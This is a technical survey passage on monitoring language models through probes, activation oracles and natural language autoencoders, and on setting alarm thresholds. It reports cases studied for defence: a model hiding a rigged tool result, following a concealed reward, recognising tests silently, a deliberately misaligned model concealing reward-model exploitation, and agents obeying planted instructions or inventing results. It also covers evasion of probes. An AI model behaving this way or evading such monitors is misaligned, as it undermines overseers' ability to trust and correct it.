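A probe learns whatever separated its training examples, which may separate other inputs less well. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about a hundred difficult prompts to find such failures. Their probe classified a question about leaving through the emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, but the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". Conversely, humour could lower the score of a serious message, and so could ethical language, as in a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". The probe could also miss a request for instructions on harassing people if a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona came first.

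More varied training data fixes some of these failures. McKenzie and colleagues' probe improved noticeably when they added just 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be deployed, and with more examples it outperformed their best prompted language model. They didn't give the language models the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes adapt better.

The cyber-misuse researchers separated variety from quantity. They trained one version of their probe only on sessions from their own automated attack campaign, and another on a mixture that also included real use and data from outside suppliers. The two training sets were about the same size, at 325,469 and 316,228 chunks:

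| Training data | Partial AUROC on campaign sessions | Partial AUROC on real and supplier sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

The mixture greatly improved detection in the unfamiliar sessions and barely reduced it in the familiar ones. A probe trained on sessions in which a language model made up the results of the agent's commands did nearly as well on sessions in which the commands really ran, scoring 0.892 instead of 0.903.

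Even the final probe, which was trained on all the sources, had a different false positive rate on each. At a single threshold, it flagged 2.5% of harmless campaign sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from real use, and about 19% of harmless sessions from one supplier of attack data, although this last estimate is very uncertain. It flagged only 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. An operator who sets the threshold on one kind of traffic can't assume that the false positive rate will be the same on another.

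Text classifiers are still better on some inputs. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03% of the same coding sessions, but it judged each session as a whole and so had fewer chances to be wrong. On isolated requests about computer attacks, all three language models in the study slightly outperformed the probe at low false positive rates.

The probe's input may also matter. Probes on SAE features generalised better than other probes in the Rakuten project (Goodfire, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*), but worse for harmful intent, so engineers would have to test both kinds on their own hazard.

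Better designs and more varied data have not solved the problem of people deliberately trying to evade probes. Kramár and colleagues compared several monitors on a collection of known jailbreaks. All but one missed more than 1% of attacks, and the exception flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. McKenzie and colleagues note that targeted attacks can fool linear probes, although many require access to the model's internals. They advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

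## Translating activations into text

A probe warns only of hazards that its developers had in mind when they trained it. A description of an activation in words might reveal others.

When Anthropic tested an early version of its language model Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text. In one conversation, the translations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Few people would have thought to look for this by training a probe for a user's supposed first language. The researchers suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

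### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, they add an activation, v, to the oracle's own residual stream, h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

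The double bars stand for a vector's magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scaling gives the added activation the same magnitude as h. If v is (3, 4), with a magnitude of 5, and h has a magnitude of 10, the oracle receives h plus (6, 8).

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant takes
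- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations

In all three cases the researchers already know the answer. But they don't have a large set of activations labelled "this model is hiding a goal", so an oracle has to generalise from questions about tone and sentiment to questions about safety.

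Oracles can sometimes identify information that a model has but doesn't state. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

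Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", so that a researcher only has to write down a question. It also warns that an oracle may infer things that the monitored model did not. The model's activations might represent several clues about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle could infer this from the clues. An alarm could then be based on the oracle's reasoning instead of the model's.

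*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and that they invent details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes may come from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and bases its answer on them. A monitor could get the same answer with less compute by reading the text.

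Asking the same question several times can filter out invented answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The method is useful to an investigator, but a monitor that relied on it would return no answer in about four out of five cases.

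### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models and doesn't need questions with known answers. The activation verbaliser (AV) turns an activation into a short text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

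The training works as follows:

1. Collect activations from one layer of the monitored model while it processes a large amount of text, and scale each to a magnitude of 1.
2. Cut some of the texts off at random points. Have another language model summarise what a model would need to be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words.
3. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
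4. Drop the summaries. For each new activation, have the verbaliser write several descriptions, and have the reconstructor turn each one back into an activation.
5. Measure each description's error, adjust both models to reduce it, and repeat from step 4.

The error, or loss, is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

loss = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The reconstructor can learn directly from the error, because the training program can calculate how a small change in the reconstructor's weights would change the error. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it chooses words, which can't be changed by small amounts. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with lower errors more likely. If three descriptions of the same activation have errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely.

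Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Starting from summaries and penalising text that strays too far from the starting style avoids this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

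To report how good the reconstructions are, researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training on summaries alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

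As with sparse autoencoders, this figure doesn't show whether the unexplained variance matters for safety. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests.

### A tool result that the model ignored

While testing Opus 4.6, auditors noticed that it sometimes disregarded the output of its tools. In one example, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

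Judging from the transcript alone, the model might have misread the result, or noticed the error and decided to conceal it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. Descriptions of the token where it gave the wrong report also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but those of the preceding tokens did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to deceive anyone.

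They checked this with an attribution graph of the model's features. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This confirms that 491 came mainly from the model's own calculation. The conclusion about deception has weaker support, because it depends mainly on which tokens' descriptions happened to mention deception.

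Another way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description reflected something the model was using, though the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

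### Unverbalised evaluation awareness

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, so developers need to know when a model recognises one. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the term "unverbalised evaluation awareness" for recognition that is present only in the model's activations.

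In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's output included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. Another language model graded whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

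On ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for conversations with users of Anthropic's chatbot.

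Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so there is no ground truth for these figures. Instead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely:

- **Tests or real use.** The measured rate was generally higher on evaluations than on transcripts from real users.
- **Steering.** They took the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matching prompt that didn't. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
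- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the most persuasive of the three, because steering changes the activations without changing the prompt. An NLA that only recognised the format of an exam question could have produced the other two results.

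The three results show that the measure moves in the right direction but not that its percentages are accurate. Because one of 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, the method is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and these errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag 4.9% of transcripts. It can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

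This procedure is close to a runtime check. One could look for a different hazard by rewriting the grader's instructions, without training a new probe, but only if the descriptions mention that hazard.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

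The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, which explained all the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, but audits with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 12% chance of success each would include at least one success about 72% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the failures. The choice of layer also mattered, since text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the model's original training text found the fake study almost immediately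 and gained nothing from an NLA.

A motive that researchers implanted may also be easier to find than the cause of an ordinary mistake. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody had implanted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

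An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but it explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Confabulation

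NLAs often produce fluent statements with invented details, which researchers call confabulation. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured this in four NLAs that Anthropic has released for public models. One judge compared each claim with the source text. Another saw only the description and had to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates:

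| Monitored model | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description these claims take up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are therefore informative even though most of their individual claims fail the check. An unsupported claim may still be true of the model, because a model can represent something that is absent from the text, and a monitor is useful partly because it might reveal this. But if readers can't trust the claims that are easy to check, they have little reason to trust the others.

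The descriptions capture themes more reliably than details. One of Lek and colleagues' source texts gave the real name of a performer who uses a stage name. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the source text supported claims about its general subject more often than claims about specific people or quotations.

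Claims that recur in an NLA's descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations share much of their context, so real information should keep appearing, while an invented name can change each time. But repetition is only a clue, because the NLA could make the same mistake at every token.

### Why a good reconstruction can still mislead

Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes gives some evidence of whether the claim is true, since a claim unrelated to the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim did more damage on average than removing a false one. But the results for single claims were noisy, and false claims on the right subject helped more than unrelated ones. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still helps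 because it indicates that the text is about Korean history.

This is an instance of a general objection. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "dog" whenever the activation was about cats and "cat" whenever it was about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the text would mislead every human reader.

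Starting from ordinary summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, so the question is how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. Denamganaï gave a language model a short, true account of a conversation and eight close variants with one or two false claims, such as "time-travelling" in place of "reality-shifting". The language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description of one activation. On a scale where 0% means the description helped no more than one from another conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. It did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the descriptions conveyed the subject but few of the details.

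A monitor can usually read the transcript, so to be useful, NLAs have to provide information that isn't in it. Denamganaï tested one such case, where a hint in the prompt sometimes changed the model's answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the hint never appeared in the NLAs' descriptions.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. The model usually did better with natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable reader may not need the NLA.

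In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up records with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which would help a monitor detect fabricated reports.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced confabulation by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. They did this only in a short final phase, because doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. More of the usual training doesn't reliably help. Their NLAs improved on every test during the first 100 rounds, but some scores later fell even as reconstruction kept improving.

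### Computing cost and continuous use

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token. Training an NLA also requires a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announce a free public service for two models, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, one user would need more than five hours to cover the 10,000-token transcript.

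For these reasons, NLAs of this kind are better suited to audits and investigations than to checking every token. Lindsey reports, however, that some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools for translating activations into text. An operator using an NLA at runtime has to choose which activations to describe. Random sampling is simple, but it can miss a hazard that appears in only a few tokens. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token response reveal the problem, a random sample of 50 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

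Bazzani and Mossing instead average the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and describe the average. Moderately wide windows made invented results easier to detect, because signs of invention appeared throughout a passage. But averaging hid secret words, because these appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn.

Another option is to run a probe on every token and use the NLA only on the passages the probe flags. This would require little computation and give a human reviewer some idea of why a passage was flagged. But the NLA would probably never be run on a hazard that nobody had listed in advance. To find such hazards, an operator would still have to run the NLA on some passages that no other monitor has flagged.

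## From monitor score to alarm and response

An operator who runs a probe on every token and uses an NLA to describe the flagged passages must still decide how high a score should raise an alarm and what the system should do next. Both decisions depend on how rare the hazard is and how much harm a false alarm does.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose a language-model service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, and 100 of them are hazardous. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 90 of the hazardous exchanges. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

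*Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses AI tools for testing computer defences, uses the general rule behind this:

odds that an alarm is genuine = odds of a hazard × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds of a hazard are about 1 to 10,000 and the true positive rate is 900 times the false positive rate, so there are about 9 genuine alarms for every 100 false ones. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% while the monitor still detected the same share of hazards.

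Raising the threshold removes false alarms without losing genuine ones only if the genuine ones score higher. In tests of common monitors for AI agents, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs, and that these often scored about the same as genuine alarms. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of hazards than real traffic, so the share of alarms that are false would probably be higher in deployment.

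### A second check

A more expensive check can examine only the cases that the monitor has flagged. If it keeps 95% of the correct alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, about 86 and 50 remain:

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| With an independent second check | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| With a second check that repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 86 | 525 | 14% |

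The last row shows why the two checks need to make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two checks from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that giving one model two prompts just produces a slower single detector.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that pairs a probe on the model's activations with a separate language model that reads the text. Their rankings of jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, whereas an earlier system had refused 0.38%. The trial doesn't show how many of the flagged exchanges should have been refused. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a design that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange.

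A false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computation, so designers can set that stage's threshold low. A low threshold also reduces the number of missed hazards, which never reach the second stage.

### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues used a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about computer security.

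These weights apply to error rates, so they are easy to misread. In the example above, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 alarms, while one percentage point of misses is a single hazard. Weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate would therefore still count one missed hazard as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

Another way is to fix the false positive rate that users will tolerate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a set of outputs known to be safe. If the monitor would raise an alarm on k of n safe outputs, they accept the threshold only if

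(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted false positive rate

With 99 safe outputs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor may flag at most four of them. This guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average, but an operator with an unlucky set of outputs could still exceed it.

A stronger guarantee requires more data. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent safe cases, even with the threshold set at the highest score among them. If a threshold's true false positive rate were above 5%, the chance that none of 59 safe cases would score above it would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. By the same formula, the 0.1% limit in the example requires 2,995 safe cases.

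Both guarantees assume that the safe cases resemble those the monitor will meet in use, and neither covers how many hazards it will catch. Schirmer and colleagues tested such monitors on a model's solutions to mathematics problems. With about 30% of correct solutions flagged, a monitor using scores from a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. A monitor using the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions, which takes almost no extra computation to read, caught about half.

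### What counts as one alarm

A monitor can give a separate verdict on each token, message or action, or one verdict on a whole task. Separate verdicts add up, like a probe's false spikes on a long input. With a 5% false positive rate for each action and independent errors, the figures for a harmless task are:

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
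| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Gao points out that if a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of actions, the share of ten-action tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks always cause the false alarms, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one. Testing more individual actions can't narrow this range, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole tasks.

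Alarm rates should be measured per unit of work that an alarm interrupts. If one alarm stops an agent's task, the false-alarm rate should be the share of harmless tasks that the monitor stops. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to fail, measures the share of failed runs with an alert, the share of successful runs with one, and how early the first alert comes.

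### Gao's audit of monitors for agents

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, tested whether monitors with good AUROCs could support an alarm policy. It covered four benchmarks and set the thresholds in advance, on separate data:

| What the monitor predicts | Monitor's input | AUROC | Caught at the 5% threshold | Caught at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | Activations and text | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
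| Refusal by the model | Activations and other predictors | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Agent obeys planted instructions | Activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Agent fails a task in a web application | Activations | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

In the third test, an agent read a tool result that contained an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times. The monitor ranked individual attempts well, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Gao's main monitors for this benchmark raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases, although their thresholds were set for a 10% false positive rate. This suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

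The fourth test had only 23 independent safe cases for setting a threshold, and even a 10% limit requires 29, so Gao's procedure did not set one. Without a threshold, the monitor could never raise an alarm, so a dashboard would have shown no false alarms.

Gao concludes that none of the four results supports a valid alarm policy, but doesn't argue that activation monitors always fail. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations raised the share caught at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%. The agent tests were also small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model. Counting ten attempts as one case is stricter than most operators would need. Still, an operator who had chosen the third monitor for its AUROC would have had almost no protection.

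### Running monitors in a live service

Companies run language models on serving engines, which process many users' requests together. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) notes that vLLM, a popular open-source engine, doesn't normally let operators write code to access a model's internal states, so a monitor that reads them needs an add-on. Khatri (2026) describes one in *Undercurrent*.

At each step, the engine puts the activations for all the tokens it is processing into one table, with a row for each token. Rows 1 to 3 might hold part of Ann's long prompt, row 4 the latest token of Ben's reply and row 5 the latest token of Cara's. By the next step, Ben's reply may have ended and Cara's may have moved to another row. A monitor with fixed row assignments could therefore stop Cara's reply because of something in Ben's. To avoid this, Undercurrent uses the engine's schedule to work out which token is in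 each row at every step. For example, if the engine has already processed 100 of Ann's tokens, rows 1 to 3 hold tokens 101 to 103.

The monitor also has to read the right activations. For some models, vLLM delays adding a layer's output to the residual stream, so a simple add-on would capture only that output and miss the rest of the stream. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. Khatri checks for this by running the same small model on two engines and requiring the captured activations to match to within 0.1%.

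Undercurrent can run a probe in two ways:

- **Inline.** The model waits for the probe's verdict, and the probe can stop the reply. On vLLM, at least one more token usually appears before the reply stops.
- **Asynchronously.** The activations go into a queue and the probe reads them while the model carries on, so it can observe but not intervene.

If an asynchronous probe is too slow, its queue fills up. Khatri tested a probe that took 0.1 seconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. When the queue discarded activations, the model kept its normal speed but the probe missed about half of them. Making the model wait for space in the queue let the probe read every activation, but output fell by 53%.

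An inline probe can also hang or crash, and on vLLM, waiting for one user's probe holds up every request in the batch. Operators can set a time limit for the probe and decide whether the system then continues without the check (**fails open**) or stops the reply (**fails closed**). Failing open suits a monitor of writing quality, while failing closed is better when an unchecked answer could be dangerous.

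After five failures in a row, Undercurrent by default returns the probe to a mode with no time limit or fallback, and logs a warning. An operator who relies on failing closed would need to act on that warning quickly.

Khatri measured how much probes slow down GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Output stayed within 7% of its normal speed in all the main tests, and some runs with probes were faster than those without, so any slowdown was too small to separate from ordinary variation. When timed directly, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri gives no figures for graphics processors, where the percentage would probably be larger because the model runs much faster.

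Spanioli and David (2026) did measure this on a graphics processor in *GateWatch*, using monitors that combine a few SAE features by simple logic. For example, a monitor might flag a message as spam if any token mentions an offer and the message doesn't end with someone's name. Gemma 2 9B kept 97–98% of its normal output with 1,000 of these monitors running at once, compared with only 66–81% with larger probes that also read every layer and token.

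False alarms can make running so many monitors impractical, even if each one needs few resources. GateWatch's monitors averaged 80.5% accuracy on 24 ordinary classification tasks. If a monitor wrongly flagged 20% of harmless exchanges, it would produce about 200,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1% each, 1,000 independent monitors would together flag 63% of harmless exchanges.

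### Handing control to a trusted backup

A chatbot can simply stop its reply after an alarm, but a moving aircraft still needs something to steer it. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017, describes a design for keeping the aircraft under control. The design treats an AI component's output as untrustworthy even when its inputs are sound. A separately certified monitor, built from conventional software, checks the component during operation. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch hands control to a simpler trusted system, which may be able to do less.

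He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, apply this design to a network that, like TaxiNet, uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centre line. They extend an earlier version by He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. In both, the researchers used a flight simulator to find conditions in which the network fails, and turned the results into rules for the monitor:

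- The network may steer only between 9:00 and 14:30. Its training images came from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow confused it.
- Dirt on the lens matters only in certain parts of the image, such as near the horizon. The monitor compares the position of a spot with a map of these areas, so a harmless spot doesn't shut the network down.
- The network's estimates must not freeze or jump around.
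- An aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing right for more than 10 seconds.

The monitor ignores brief lapses to avoid too many false alarms, but this tolerance uses up some of the safety margin. One rule proposed by He and colleagues raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course for over 10 seconds. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course at 5 metres per second, the speed limit in another of their rules, would drift almost 9 metres sideways in that time. In many of their simulations, a run failed if the aircraft got 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the line.

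He and Schumann also add a second network, which performs worse overall but copes better with dirt. When a spot appears in a critical area, the switch selects this network. If neither network is suitable, the trusted backup takes over. Backup options in the earlier paper include estimating the position from speed and direction, and stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. Another rule limits how often the switch can go back and forth, and a gradual handover avoids sudden movements that might damage the aircraft.

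Several rules use the network's own estimates of position and direction, which is the main weakness. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, the rule about the right edge won't raise an alarm. A satellite navigation signal can help, but He and Schumann don't treat it as verified. The second network isn't a trusted component either, so the safety of switching to it depends on the rules that select it.

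### Choosing a response

A language-model service rarely has a simple trusted system that can take over a conversation, but it has other options:

| Response | Effect on a real hazard | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Helps a later investigation but stops nothing | Some loss of privacy |
| Send it to a reviewer | Stops it if the review finishes in time | The reviewer's time, and a delay if the system waits |
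| Slow down | Leaves more time to react | A delay |
| Refuse or stop | Prevents any further harm from that reply or task | A lost answer or an unfinished task |
| Switch to a backup | Replaces the suspect output | Worse performance, and the risk of the switch itself |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. An operator can log every exchange with a moderately high score and refuse only those with a very high one. Staff time limits human review. At five minutes per alarm, the 1,090 alarms in the first example would take about 91 hours, and the 136 left after the second check would take about 11. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* notes that repeated false warnings can make people less willing to respond to later ones.

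False alarms also affect some users much more than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. A service that refused every flagged prompt would therefore refuse harmless security questions at almost ten times the rate of ordinary prompts. An average can hide such differences, as with one of Gao's monitors, which had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging application Slack.

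Users can work around a false alarm more easily if they know about it. Researchers can appeal an open refusal or use another tool, but they may build on an answer that was weakened without their knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic reversed a policy of hidden safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 after a backlash (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

The timing of an alarm also matters. In the mathematics test by Schirmer and colleagues, simple thresholds typically detected a wrong solution about halfway through, so a user reading along would already have seen half of it. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. If the agent has deleted an old database but not yet restored the new one, a false alarm that stops it could do more harm than letting it finish.

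## Testing monitors and arguing safety from them

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage, so an operator needs good evidence about a monitor before allowing it to stop the agent. For most published monitors, researchers report an AUROC on held-out examples. A high AUROC doesn't show what the monitor's score measures or whether the monitor will still work after the next model update.

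### Comparing a monitor with a text-only check

A model computes its activations from the text it reads. Anyone with the text and the weights could compute them again, so in principle the activations add nothing to a prediction that already makes full use of both. Gao writes this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the outcome, A is the activation and O is everything the model has read. I is the mutual information, which here measures how much A would help someone predict Y if they already knew O and could analyse it without limit.

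A probe can outperform a real text classifier because the classifier has limits and the monitored model has already done much of the analysis. The probe's advantage therefore depends on which text check it is compared with, and it doesn't prove that the model has a hidden intention.

Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks included this comparison. The figures below are the shares of hazards caught at thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. "Visible information" means the text and, for the agent, details such as which tools it was using:

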